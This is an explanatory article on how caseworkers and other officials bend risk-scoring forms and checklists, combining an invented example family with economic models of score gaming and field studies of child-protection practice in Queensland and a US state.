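# How officials bend the checklists and scoring tools meant to constrain them

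## What scoring tools are for and how they can be bent

A scoring tool is a form or checklist that turns answers about a case into a total, a category or a recommended decision. Child protection agencies use them to decide which families need a visit, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare offices, schools and banks have versions for benefits, placements and loans. The official or professional who fills in the form is the rater. Agencies adopt these tools largely so that the outcome of a case will not depend on which rater handles it. But the rater still supplies the answers, and a rater who has already decided what should happen can choose the answers that lead to it. The total then reflects the rater's opinion, though it still looks like a measurement of the case.

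### Why agencies want them

Left to themselves, raters disagree a lot. In 2010 Minnesota's 84 county and two tribal child protection agencies screened more than 56,500 allegations of maltreatment, deciding whether each called for a response. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, in *Child Protection Screening* (2012), judged that the agencies generally did this in a reasonable and deliberative way, but found that they differed in which allegations they let through, partly because state law was vague about risk. The auditors gave ten hypothetical cases to the workers who make these decisions. As the advocacy group NCCPR reported in *Child welfare in Minnesota* (2012), the workers were unanimous on none of the ten and came close to agreement on only three. NCCPR, a critic of the child protection system, called it arbitrary and cruel, a much harsher verdict than the auditors'. But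 even on the auditors' reading, a family's chance of getting a response depends partly on where it lives.

A shared form can reduce differences in how people judge the same case. The California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse for Child Welfare (CEBC) summarises a 1999 study in which Baird and colleagues compared three risk tools on 80 reports of abuse or neglect. Two used items that experts had agreed on. The third, part of a widely used set called Structured Decision Making (SDM), was actuarial, meaning its items and weights came from statistics on which families later had trouble. Raters agreed far more often with one another when they used the actuarial tool, though they did not come near perfect agreement with any of the three.

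Agencies also hope that a formula will predict better than a person. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for this in 1954. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the statistical prediction did about as well as the clinician's or better. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found much the same.

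Formulas have only a modest advantage over expert judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put it at about 10 per cent on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the choice made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

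Some of this evidence is also old and weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the existing reviews of structured risk judgements and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89 per cent had serious methodological problems. Many had used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for expert judgement. So Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement. They found 31, covering 45,673 judgements, and the tools' total scores still predicted offending better. In medical diagnosis, however, prediction rules rarely beat the clinician, according to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015).

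Tools for assessing risk to children predict harm better than chance, but not very accurately. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, pooled 28 studies of 27 tools and found an AUC of 0.686. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who came to harm had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen child who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tools that guide practitioners through the evidence but leave the final decision to them did better than actuarial ones (0.662). An earlier meta-analysis by van der Put and colleagues found the reverse, so it is unclear which type is more accurate. At this level of accuracy, a caseworker who disagrees with a tool's rating of a family will sometimes be right.

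This evidence leaves a gap that matters for bending, because a formula removes judgement from how the answers are combined but not from the answers themselves. Grove and Meehl ask whether a human or an equation should combine a given set of data about a person, and that data can include an interviewer's own ratings. The 2015 medical review has a similar caveat, because its studies applied each rule independently of the doctor's judgement, and a rule may perform differently once doctors use it themselves.

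Officials may value scoring tools mainly because a number and a method are easier to defend than a hunch, and only secondarily for accuracy. The historian Theodore Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal of reaching conclusions by following rules rather than personal judgement. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that officials and professions adopt such rules when outsiders distrust them. His best example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. After a 1936 act, the Corps could get a flood-control project authorised only if it found that benefits exceeded costs, which amounts to a scoring tool with a cut-off at a ratio of one. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from public canals and dams, then attacked the numbers in congressional hearings, and this forced the Corps to spell out its methods in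 detail.

A rater can have that protection without following the spirit of the rules. Porter writes that rules are "never self-enforcing", and that accountants make many quiet judgements behind the appearance of routine calculation. Tax codes grow because accountants find loopholes, the authorities write new rules to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new rules.

### One family, one form

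The Pruitts, an invented family, are a mother, her partner and two children aged six and two. A neighbour has reported shouting. The caseworker visits, then fills in this short form, which is also invented.

| Item | Points available | The Pruitts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports about the household | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | Two reports: 1 |
| Child under three in the home | 1 | Yes: 1 |
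| Police call-out for violence between the adults in the past twelve months | 2 | Yes, eleven months ago: 2 |
| Caregiver has a current drinking or drug problem | 2 | None known: 0 |
| Caregiver does not cooperate with the agency | 1 | Missed one appointment, kept the next: 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** |

The questions are the items, and the points are their weights. The cut-off, the score at which the recommended decision changes, is 5. The consequence is what the agency does at each score. At 5 or more, it opens a case and a caseworker visits regularly; at 4 or less, it closes the file and sends a list of local services. The form also allows an override, an open and recorded decision to depart from the result without changing the score. On this form, an override needs a written reason and a supervisor's signature.

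Ratings often have consequences for the rater too. Under SDM, as CEBC describes it, a very high-risk family gets four face-to-face contacts a month and a moderate-risk family gets two, so a caseworker who chooses between those categories also sets part of their own workload.

### Eight ways to get the wanted result

The Pruitts' caseworker has come away convinced that the agency should open a case. She has an honest 4 and needs a 5.

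The mildest method is to reinterpret a vague item. The mother missed an appointment, so the caseworker decides that she "does not cooperate", and the total is 5. Nothing the caseworker has entered is plainly false, and another rater might have ticked the same box without trying to change the score. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) gives an extreme example from prisons, where guards file reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which can mean a dirty look. The form doesn't show that an item was stretched. To find out, a supervisor would have to give the same facts to somebody with no stake in the result, or look at how one caseworker answers the item across many families.

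The caseworker can also go looking for evidence, or avoid it. Although nobody has mentioned drinking, she rings the mother's former partner, then the landlord, then another neighbour, and stops at the first person who says the mother drinks too much. That adds two points, bringing the total to 6. A colleague who wanted to close the file would make no such calls and might also skip the police check, which would bring the total down to 2. Such omissions are very hard to catch because the case log should show any calls that were made, but not the ones that were skipped.

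Or she can change an answer, entering three earlier reports where there were two, which again makes the total 5. This is risky because a second person can check the number of earlier reports against a record. A false entry about drinking would be safer, though her own notes might contradict it. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared caseworkers' notes with their scores on a risk form called WARM and found significant inconsistencies. Such a mismatch could be a sign that a caseworker changed an answer to steer the result, but haste or a confusing item could produce it just as easily. According to the paper, agencies now feed two decades of data from such forms into algorithms, so a false answer can go on affecting decisions about other families.

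Re-running the form requires less planning. The caseworker enters her honest answers, gets a score of 4, goes back, changes the cooperation item, gets a 5 and saves. She doesn't need to know the weights, because she can see how each change affects the score. These changes are easy to trace if the system keeps every draft with its time, but they leave no trail if it keeps only the final version.

A caseworker can also change the score by choosing when to fill in the form, even if every answer is true. Suppose the school has told her that it will file its own report next week. If she waits until then, the household will have three earlier reports and a total of 5. A colleague who wanted a lower score could wait five weeks, until the police call-out is more than a year old, and the Pruitts would drop to 2. The dates on file would show the delay, but most delays are explained by a heavy caseload.

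An official can also choose a different tool or version. Perhaps the agency has a separate form with a lower cut-off for households with a child under three, and the caseworker could use either form for the Pruitts. The file will show which one she used, but probably not whether she tried the other first. Porter describes a larger case from California. The Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River, and a presidential directive said that the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits should decide which agency got the project. Each agency measured the benefits by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. The open political fight lasted more than a decade.

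The caseworker could instead override openly. She leaves the 4 unchanged, writes down why she thinks the form has missed something, and asks her supervisor to sign. This leaves the most complete record, and the agency can later check how such families fared. But it takes more work than ticking a box, and it may start an argument she could lose.

Last, she can ignore the result. She files the 4 and keeps visiting anyway, or talks the mother into accepting "voluntary" help. This is formal compliance, meaning she completes the tool as required but doesn't let it guide her decision. Comparing the recommended action with the actual one can reveal this. CEBC lists that comparison among the checks on whether an agency is using SDM properly, along with case reading, tests of agreement between raters, and completion rates. Completion rates would not reveal the problem, because the caseworker has completed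 a form in every version of the story so far.

Stretching an item, steering the evidence, entering a falsehood and re-running the form are all input manipulation, which means changing the answers so that the tool gives the wanted result. Timing is a borderline case. An override is different because anyone reading the file can still see the 4.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general problem has two famous statements, neither of them about checklists. While discussing monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* notes that Goodhart called this a throwaway remark. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more concisely, saying that a measure stops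 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For a risk form, the regularity is that families with high scores come to harm more often than families with low ones. Suppose 100 families honestly score at or above the cut-off of 5, and 30 of them later come to harm. Caseworkers then lift another 50 families into that group, of whom 6 come to harm. The group's rate of harm falls from 30 per cent to 24 per cent, so a high score is now a weaker sign of danger. But if the caseworkers know things the form leaves out, and 18 of the 50 come to harm, the rate rises to 32 per cent. Bending always breaks the link between the score and the written items, but whether it also makes the score a worse guide to danger depends on what the raters know and want.

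The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to damage the very activity it was supposed to track. The second point, about harm to the process itself, adds to Goodhart. For example, a caseworker looking for a fifth point spends the visit asking about drinking, when she might have found out what the children need.

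*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the law covers several distinct kinds of failure. In most familiar examples, the person being scored does the gaming. Mrs Pruitt might hide the bottles before the visit, or say that the police had come for the couple next door, and the caseworker would record a false answer in good faith. In rater gaming, the caseworker bends the score, and neither the family nor its story has to change.

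Manipulation also differs from honest error. A tired caseworker who miscounts earlier reports is as likely to count too few as too many, and has no reason to stop at the cut-off of 5. An official who manipulates the answers pushes the score in one direction and tends to stop once it is high enough. This can produce bunching, an unnatural pile-up of scores just on the favourable side of a cut-off.

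The caseworker in between has formed a view of the mother and sincerely sees the missed appointment as a refusal to cooperate, so she has bent the form without knowing it. A file can show that answers lean towards a result, but it can rarely show whether anyone intended that.

### Why officials need room to move

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gives the best reason not to treat all of this as cheating. He studied teachers, police officers, social workers, lower-court judges and other officials who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over what happens to people. He called them street-level bureaucrats, and thought their discretion was nearly impossible to remove. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format. The public also wants officials to consider each person individually and to be compassionate and flexible as well as impartial. And discretion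 helps make the welfare state legitimate, because it lets workers respect themselves and lets clients believe that the worker can do something for them.

Adding rules does not solve this. In Lipsky's account, welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that nobody could follow more than the basics. Police officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw. With too many cases and too little time, workers develop shortcuts that agency policy forbids but the agency needs in order to function, and managers often tolerate them. Lipsky also describes veterans' hospitals whose rules barred them from treating outpatients, although many patients needed treatment but not a bed. A doctor treating such a patient could not follow both the rule and good medical sense. The Pruitts' caseworker may be in a similar position if she saw the mother go quiet whenever her partner spoke,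 and the form has no item for that.

These officials need discretion, but Lipsky says that at worst they use it to give in to favouritism and stereotyping. His examples include Boston judges who sent more defendants to pretrial diversion programmes than the programmes could take, sometimes disregarding their strict eligibility rules. The programmes were an alternative to prosecution and jail. The referrals may have helped some defendants, but they also spared the judges an unpleasant choice between jail and release. Administrators found it hard to refuse because they depended on the judges for referrals.

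Evans and Harris (2004), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, conclude that discretion is neither good nor bad in itself. It can be a professional asset, an opening for abuse, or a way for politicians to hide that they have left a hard decision to someone else. They add that more rules may create more discretion. Each new item needs interpreting too, so a form with fifteen items would give the Pruitts' caseworker ten more places to look for a point.

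## What formal models predict when raters can alter scores

The Pruitts' caseworker needed one more point. If she had needed three, she might have given up, because a bigger change is harder to justify and easier to catch. Economists build formal models of this sort of reasoning, in which a rater weighs the gain from a false score against the difficulty and risk of giving it, then chooses whatever leaves her best off. Real raters don't make these calculations, but the models predict quite precisely where false scores should turn up. They also lead to some unintuitive advice, such as giving a good question less weight than seems warranted.

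### A rater facing a cut-off

In a simple model, a rater fills in a form with a maximum of 100 points. She knows the honest score, x, and reports a score, r. If r reaches the cut-off, t, she gains b, which might be a bribe, a lighter workload or the satisfaction of getting a family some help. She loses k(r − x)²/2 by misreporting, where a higher k means that false answers are riskier or more unpleasant for her. Because the gap between the two scores is squared, she loses sixteen times as much from a four-point lie as from a one-point lie.

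If x is already at or above t, she has nothing to gain from lying and reports x. If x is below t, a score somewhere between x and t would cost her something and bring her nothing, and a score above t would cost more than t and bring no more. That leaves two sensible choices. She can report x and get nothing, or report t and get b − k(t − x)²/2. She prefers t whenever

k(t − x)²/2 < b, which is the same as t − x < √(2b/k).

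So she reports every case with an honest score between t − √(2b/k) and t at exactly t. The distance √(2b/k) is her reach.

Suppose the cut-off is 50, b = 8 and k = 1. Her reach is √16, or 4 points. Raising a family's score from 47 to 50 costs her 4.5 and brings her 8, so she does it. Raising one from 45 would cost 12.5, so she doesn't. At 46 the cost and the gain are equal, and we can assume that she reports the true score. If k rises to 4, her reach falls to √4, or 2 points, so quadrupling the cost of misreporting only halves her reach. Doubling the cost would cut her reach by 29 per cent.

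Suppose there are ten families at each whole-number score. With k = 1, the rater moves every family at 47, 48 and 49 up to the cut-off of 50, so forty families appear there. With k = 4, she moves only those at 49, so twenty do. This excess of families at the cut-off is called bunching, and it comes with a gap just below.

The pattern is less obvious when raters disagree. Suppose half of them want families at 50 or above, and the other half, who can move scores just as far, want them at 49 or below. With k = 1, twenty families end up at 49 and twenty at 50, with shortages on either side. A researcher who compared only the numbers of families just above and just below the cut-off would find no difference, although raters had altered many of the scores.

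If every rater could raise a score by up to 4 points, the agency could move the cut-off from 50 to 54. Raters could then lift only families with honest scores above 50 over the new cut-off, so roughly the right families would qualify. But an honest rater would report a family's score of 52 as 52, and that family would lose its place because other raters inflate their scores.

### A payment for every point

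Now drop the cut-off and let the rater gain s for every point. A school might receive a grant that grows with each point of need its staff record for a pupil. The rater's payoff is sr − k(r − x)²/2. Each extra point brings her s, while the cost of going slightly further is k(r − x), so she stops where the two are equal:

r = x + s/k.

With s = 2 and k = 1, she adds two points to every case, so an honest 30 becomes 32 and an honest 70 becomes 72. Scores don't pile up and the cases stay in the same order, except at the top of the scale, where honest scores of 98, 99 and 100 all become 100.

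Families stay in the same order only if raters are alike. Suppose a casual rater has k = 1 and so adds two points, while a cautious one has k = 4 and adds half a point. A family with an honest 50 gets 52 from the casual rater, while a needier family with an honest 51 gets 51.5 from the cautious one. Any two families less than 1.5 points apart can switch places depending on who rates them.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) finds the same split in a model with several items, where the person being scored does the distorting. If everyone can distort equally well, whoever reads the score can subtract the distortion. If people differ, the reader can't tell a high honest score with little distortion from a lower honest score with more. When raters do the distorting, each one fills in many forms, so an agency that assigns families to them at random can compare their averages and correct for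 the generous raters. That correction fails when a rater inflates the scores of only some families.

### Why higher stakes can spoil a score

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) builds a general theory on these differences between people. In its model, each person has a "natural action", which is what she would do if nobody were judging her by it, and a "gaming ability", which is how easily she can raise the observed result. Observers know that people game and allow for it as best they can. Even so, as the stakes rise, the observed result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

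In the per-point model, a reported score is the honest score plus s times 1/k, where 1/k represents the rater's gaming ability. Suppose that gaming ability has the same variance as honest scores and is uncorrelated with them. Honest scores then account for 80 per cent of the variance in reported scores when s is 0.5, and half when s is 1. When s is 2, they account for only 20 per cent, and the rest comes from differences in gaming ability between raters.

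"Ability" is a slightly misleading word here because it covers more than skill. In slides on their later work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) also include the private gain from a better result and the willingness to cheat. For a caseworker, these two probably matter more than skill, since ticking a different box takes no skill.

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing a score to a new observer can make it less informative for the existing ones. Suppose an agency uses a risk form only to decide which families to visit, then starts using the same scores to assign work to its staff. Caseworkers now have a second reason to alter the answers, so the form may become a worse guide to which families need a visit.

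Higher stakes do not always have this effect. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu studied a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their school or as an admission exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared for it. Yet scores on that exam were also more informative about how students later did at college. Presumably whatever helped students prepare also helped them in college.

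The parallel is loose, because a caseworker who changes an answer doesn't teach the family anything. But her willingness to change it could be informative if she knows something about the family that isn't on the form.

### Giving less weight to answers that people can alter

An agency that knows people will game its score can choose how much weight to give it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the best choice. In their model, the agency makes its decision by multiplying the reported score by a weight and adding a constant. The model assumes that the agency can announce the weight and stick to it. People then raise their scores in proportion to the weight, just as the rater above adds s/k. The agency's only aim is to match its decisions to the honest scores as closely as possible.

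In the worked example, honest scores and gaming ability again vary by the same amount and are unrelated. An agency that studied the data before anyone had a reason to game would choose a weight of 1. Once people responded to that weight, the best-fitting weight would fall to 0.5. If the agency switched to 0.5, people would game less and the best-fitting weight would rise to 0.8. After several more rounds, the weight would settle at about 0.68, where it is the best fit for the data it produces.

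The best weight is about 0.59, lower than the 0.68 at which the agency makes the best possible use of the scores it receives. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the agency's decisions almost no worse for a given set of scores. It also gives people less reason to game the scores, which makes them more accurate. The agency should therefore keep lowering the weight until a further reduction would lose as much from underusing the scores as it would gain from making them more accurate.

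Their formula for the agency's error gives the size of the benefit, assuming the agency also adjusts the constant to cancel out average inflation.

| Weight on the reported score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 1 (trust it fully) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (refit until the weight settles) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (the best weight to commit to) | 0.29 |

Fully trusting a gamed score is as bad here as ignoring it. Most of the improvement comes from recognising that people game the score, and deliberately underweighting it reduces the error by only about another 9 per cent. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain from underweighting can be much larger when the people with the lowest honest scores game the most, which is roughly what happens when a rater inflates low scores and leaves high ones alone.

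The lower weight is hard to maintain. With the weight at 0.59, people game the score less, and a statistician who examined the new data would correctly conclude that, for those data, the score deserved a weight of 0.74. But if the agency adopted that weight, gaming would increase again. This is a problem for actuarial tools, because each routine update of their weights would tend to undo the underweighting.

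Frankel and Kartik's reasoning suggests cutting the weight most on a form's most easily altered items. They suggest that a credit score should give more weight to the length of someone's credit history and less to how much of their credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate. On the Pruitts' form, the agency might cut "caregiver does not cooperate" from one point to half a point. Stretching that item would then take the family from 4 to 4.5, still below the cut-off. The drawback is that if a parent really did refuse all contact, the score would rise by less than it should.

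Ball adds that the best scoring rule gives some items too little weight and others too much, so that the total is still right on average. An item's weight needs a bigger cut if people differ more in how well they can distort the item. It also needs a bigger cut if the item is more informative about what the agency wants to know, because an informative item would normally carry a lot of weight and so attract the most distortion.

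In Ball's model, an intermediary calculates the total and the decision-maker never sees the individual items. This helps the decision-maker stick to the rule's weights, because they can't react more strongly to an item that the rule underweights. The model might fit a supervisor who sees only the total, but it doesn't fit a caseworker who both fills in the form and decides what happens next, since she knows all the answers.

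Some evidence supports designing a rule with gaming in mind. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues (2023), who estimated how people would manipulate their data and built those estimates into a rule. That rule outperformed one that ignored manipulation.

The advice can reverse if gaming ability is worth knowing about. If the agency in the worked example wanted to track a mixture of honest score and gaming ability, with gaming ability making up more than about 38 per cent, it should set the weight above the point where refitting settles. The Brazilian exam may be such a case. An agency that also worries about the time its staff waste on gaming should instead cut the weight further.

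### Why more criteria can make targeting worse

Adding questions to a scoring tool usually makes it more accurate on paper, because each one captures something that the others miss. Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues argue in *Targeting with Agents* (2013) that this can backfire when the official who applies the tool is corruptible. They study proxy means tests, which use visible signs of poverty, such as the quality of a house, in place of income that nobody can check. In their model, adding indicators may make the rule describe poverty better but also make it harder for the government to get the official to follow it, so benefits can go to the wrong people more often.

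An invented example shows how a longer form could sort households less accurately once officials take bribes. An inspector has time to check three answers on each form. If the form has only three questions, she catches every false answer. If it has twelve and she picks three at random, she catches a single false answer a quarter of the time. Suppose a household offers the official a bribe of 40 to enter one false answer, and the fine if he is caught is 100. His expected fine is 100 on the short form, so he refuses, but only 25 on the long form, so he accepts. Suppose also that the short form sorts 75 of 100 households correctly, and the long form would sort 85 correctly if filled in honestly. If bribes put 15 of those 85 in the wrong group, the long form sorts only 70 correctly.

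Niehaus and colleagues looked for the conditions behind this trade-off in India, where a Below Poverty Line card entitles a household to various benefits. The official rules had some effect, since less eligible households were less likely to have a card and paid larger bribes to get one. But *Targeting with Agents* describes both patterns as weak and violations as widespread, and the distribution of cards favoured the poor much less than the rules did. Niehaus and colleagues also tested whether officials broke the rules to help households that were poor in ways the official criteria missed, and found at most weak signs of this. These data show that the rules were poorly enforced, as the argument requires, but they do not directly compare a long rule with a short one.

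*The pursuit of simplicity* (Asri, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to that comparison. It uses household surveys from 2004–05 and 2011–12 to study pensions for poor elderly people in seven Indian states. Between the surveys, some states cut the number of eligibility criteria, some made the criteria easier to check, and some did both. For instance, in 2007 the national scheme replaced "destitution", which officials could interpret as they liked, with possession of a Below Poverty Line card. Where criteria became easier to check, fewer eligible people went without a pension. Having fewer criteria did not reliably help, and neither change significantly reduced the share of pensions going to ineligible people.

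This suggests that the number of questions matters less than whether a second person can check the answers against a record or by observation. A form with twelve such questions might be safer than one with three vague ones. Other things also changed in these states, though. Asri and colleagues found that the ruling party's ideology affected how well the pensions reached the right people. A checkable answer can also depend on information that can't be checked. Anyone can see whether a pensioner's household has a Below Poverty Line card, but Niehaus and colleagues found officials taking bribes for those cards.

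One could take the argument further and drop the test altogether. In *Redistribution, Rent-Seeking, and the Welfare Effect of a Universal Basic Income in India*, Lawson and Spears (2026) argue that targeting has an easily overlooked social cost because it lets local officials extract money while they decide who counts as poor. In an earlier version, they concluded that this cost might be enough to make a universal payment the best policy for India. A child protection agency can't drop its test in the same way, because it can't visit every family.

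### Predictions that researchers can test

The models have several consequences that researchers can look for in records or experiments:

- Scores should pile up at the cut-off, with a matching shortage on the unfavourable side. Colombian poverty scores and bank loan ratings offer places to look for this.
- The pile should draw in cases from further away when more depends on the result, and from less far when audits or centralised scoring make false answers costlier.
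- Raters who don't know the cut-off can't aim for it, so hiding it should shrink the pile. But this won't work if they can re-run the form.
- When each point brings money, scores should rise across the whole range, and different raters' scores for the same case should drift further apart as the payment grows.
- Vague or private items should move more than verifiable ones.
- Higher stakes should weaken the link between scores and later outcomes, unless the gaming carries useful information of its own.

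Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. For example, scores may cluster at 50 because raters like round numbers. If the agency moved the cut-off to 53 and the cluster moved with it, a preference for round numbers would not explain the change.

### What the models leave out

The simple model assumes that each case has one honest score and that the rater knows it. But on a real form, a rater could reasonably mark "does not cooperate" as true or false for the same mother. She may feel free to choose any answer she could defend, but very uncomfortable going beyond that. How far she is willing to move a score would then depend mostly on how vague the form is, and quadrupling the penalty for lying might hardly change it.

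Self-deception is even harder to include in these models. A caseworker who has talked herself into believing that the mother is hostile does not think she is lying, so a penalty for lying will not deter her. She also has no reason to stop at the cut-off. If she is sure that the family is dangerous, she may raise its score on every item and report 58 instead of 50. Scores distorted in this way would not bunch at the cut-off, so an agency that found no bunching could not conclude that its raters were scoring honestly.

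Professional duty can be added to the model as a fixed penalty, c, for any false answer. The rater's reach becomes √(2(b − c)/k). With b = 8, k = 1 and c = 6, it falls from 4 points to 2, and if c is 8 or more she never lies. Some raters would then stay honest even one point short of the cut-off, so the hole below it would be only partly empty. But duty can also encourage lying. A caseworker may feel that she owes more to a child than to a form, and be ashamed to report the honest 4.

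The value a rater places on getting a family to the cut-off, b, varies with her sympathy for that family. Suppose two families both have an honest score of 47 and the rater's k is 1. She likes the first family, so her b is 8 for them and 2 for the second family, which gives her a reach of 4 points for the first and 2 for the second. She reports the first family at 50 and the second at 47. Neither a higher cut-off nor a correction for her average generosity would give the two families the same score again.

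## Child protection: what researchers saw caseworkers do

The simple model in the last section reduces a rater's reasons for bending a score to one number, b. Researchers who spent time with caseworkers found many different reasons, including loyalty to a good foster home, distrust of the form, and fear of what a high score would do to a parent. They also met caseworkers who had no reason to alter a score because nobody acted on it. Most of this evidence comes from caseworkers' own descriptions of their habits, some of them very frank.

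### How the SDM forms work

SDM is a set of forms, one for each main decision in a case. The Children's Research Center in Wisconsin developed it. More than 30 US states were using it when Bosk studied caseworkers' decisions in two of them for *All Unhappy Families* (2015). An intake form helps staff decide whether to respond to a report. A safety assessment covers immediate danger to the child, and a risk assessment estimates how likely the family is to mistreat a child in future. Later forms help staff plan services and decide whether a child in care can go home.

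The risk assessment works like the Pruitts' form but is longer. Many items are yes-or-no questions, while others, such as the number of children in the home, have a range of answers. The total score puts the family at low, moderate, high or intensive risk. A second person could easily check some answers, such as the children's ages or the number of past investigations. Other items depend much more on the caseworker's judgment, such as whether a parent "currently has a substance abuse problem" or takes the incident less seriously than the department does. Bosk notes that workers usually agree on the first kind of item and often disagree on the second.

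The forms for planning services use scales rather than yes-or-no questions. Caseworkers rate a family on areas such as parenting skills, drug use and support from friends and relatives. In both states Bosk studied, the service plan had to address the three areas with the highest scores.

Override rules often let caseworkers raise a family's risk level but not lower it. *Risk assessment approaches in child protection*, an overview from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, describes a rule that lets practitioners raise the risk category by one level if they think the score is too low. In the stricter of Bosk's two states, caseworkers could also raise the level but not lower it. Such a rule makes sense if the agency's worst fear is leaving a child in a dangerous home. But a caseworker who thinks the form has exaggerated the danger can't openly correct the result, so she must either accept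 it or change the answers.

The developers didn't intend the score to decide a case alone. According to the Children's Research Center, staff should test each result against the family's view and the worker's own judgement, and if these conflict, people should talk until they resolve the difference. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open who decides if they can't agree.

### Queensland: paperwork beside the decision

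Gillingham and Humphreys studied how practitioners in Queensland's Department of Child Safety used four of the SDM tools. Their ethnographic study, *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), examined daily work in its usual setting during the early stages of a case, when staff take in a report and investigate it. The practitioners were not using the tools as the designers had intended.

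Gillingham (2009) looked more closely at one of these tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, which was supposed to help direct services to the children who most needed them. It failed to do this because practitioners complied only formally. They saw the tool as "just another form to fill in" and did not use it when making decisions.

Gillingham and Humphreys also found that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. Gillingham took this up again in *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), asking in the subtitle whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". New staff have the most to gain from a form that lists what to look for, but they may learn to finish the form before they learn to assess a family. Participants in Gillingham's research thought better professional education would improve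 decisions more than the tools had.

Queensland still requires SDM. Under Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making*, a policy in force since 10 April 2025 and due for review in April 2027, staff "will use" it together with their professional judgement and their knowledge of the law and procedures. The policy covers a safety assessment and separate assessments of the child's and the parents' strengths and needs, but not the Family Risk Evaluation Tool. It has no rule for cases where a tool and a practitioner disagree, and it refers staff to a practice manual for their detailed responsibilities.

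### A state where the score decides

The stricter state Bosk studied, which she calls State A, left caseworkers much less room to ignore the form. Its legislature required SDM in all child protection casework, and the state tied the risk level to five categories.

| Category | What the investigation found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| V | No evidence of maltreatment, or the agency could not find the family | No action |
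| IV | Too little evidence of maltreatment | The agency recommends voluntary services if there is any risk |
| III | Enough evidence, with low or moderate risk | The family needs community services |
| II | Enough evidence, with high risk | The family must work with the agency, and the perpetrator's name goes on a state register |
| I | Enough evidence, with high or intensive risk and a need to go to court | The agency asks a court to remove the child, and the name goes on the register |

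Caseworkers and their supervisors judged for themselves whether there was "enough evidence", meaning that maltreatment was more likely than not. If they decided there was, the form's score usually determined whether the case was a Category II or III. One caseworker described a mother whose job with children was at risk because her score had put her in Category II. Her points came largely from having four children, a childhood history of abuse, a violent husband and a child with mental health problems. The caseworker would have offered her voluntary services.

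Bosk interviewed 35 caseworkers from three area offices, for one to three hours each. She asked them to talk through a typical neglect case, their most recent finished case, a hard one and an easy one. If they hadn't mentioned SDM by then, she brought it up herself, and then went through the forms for those same cases. This was a good way to find out whether a form mattered, because caseworkers had several chances to explain a decision before she asked about the form.

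Eleven of the 35 said they decided first and filled in the risk assessment afterwards. One of them, whom Bosk calls Matt, would start writing up his conclusion before he had looked at the result. He might open his report by calling the case a Category III, and he said the form gave the same category 99.9 per cent of the time. When it didn't, he told Bosk, "I've got to go back and fix it." He would either go through the answers again and decide that something he had counted as a problem wasn't such a big one, or change the category in his report.

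The 99.9 per cent is a poor measure of how well the form agreed with Matt's judgement. He knew the questions well and had already decided which category he wanted when he answered them. He could have stretched several answers on the first pass without noticing, and would then have needed to "fix" only the cases where that had not been enough.

Other caseworkers described items that could be answered either way. William's example was the item about a current drug or alcohol problem. If a parent had entered treatment voluntarily and was doing very well, he said, one caseworker would answer yes because the parent was still in treatment, and another would answer no because the problem was under control. William would answer no. Jackie described a mother whose former husband had beaten her many times but whose current relationship was not violent. Jackie thought she could defend either answer,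 and she said she considered the register when scoring a case. The items were vague, like those on the Pruitts' form, but here a caseworker's reading of one could help put somebody on the register of child abusers.

Jennifer knew that she was supposed to complete the safety assessment at the start of her investigation, when she first established whether the child was safe. Instead, she completed it along with the risk assessment when she was ready to close the investigation, too late for either form to guide what she looked for.

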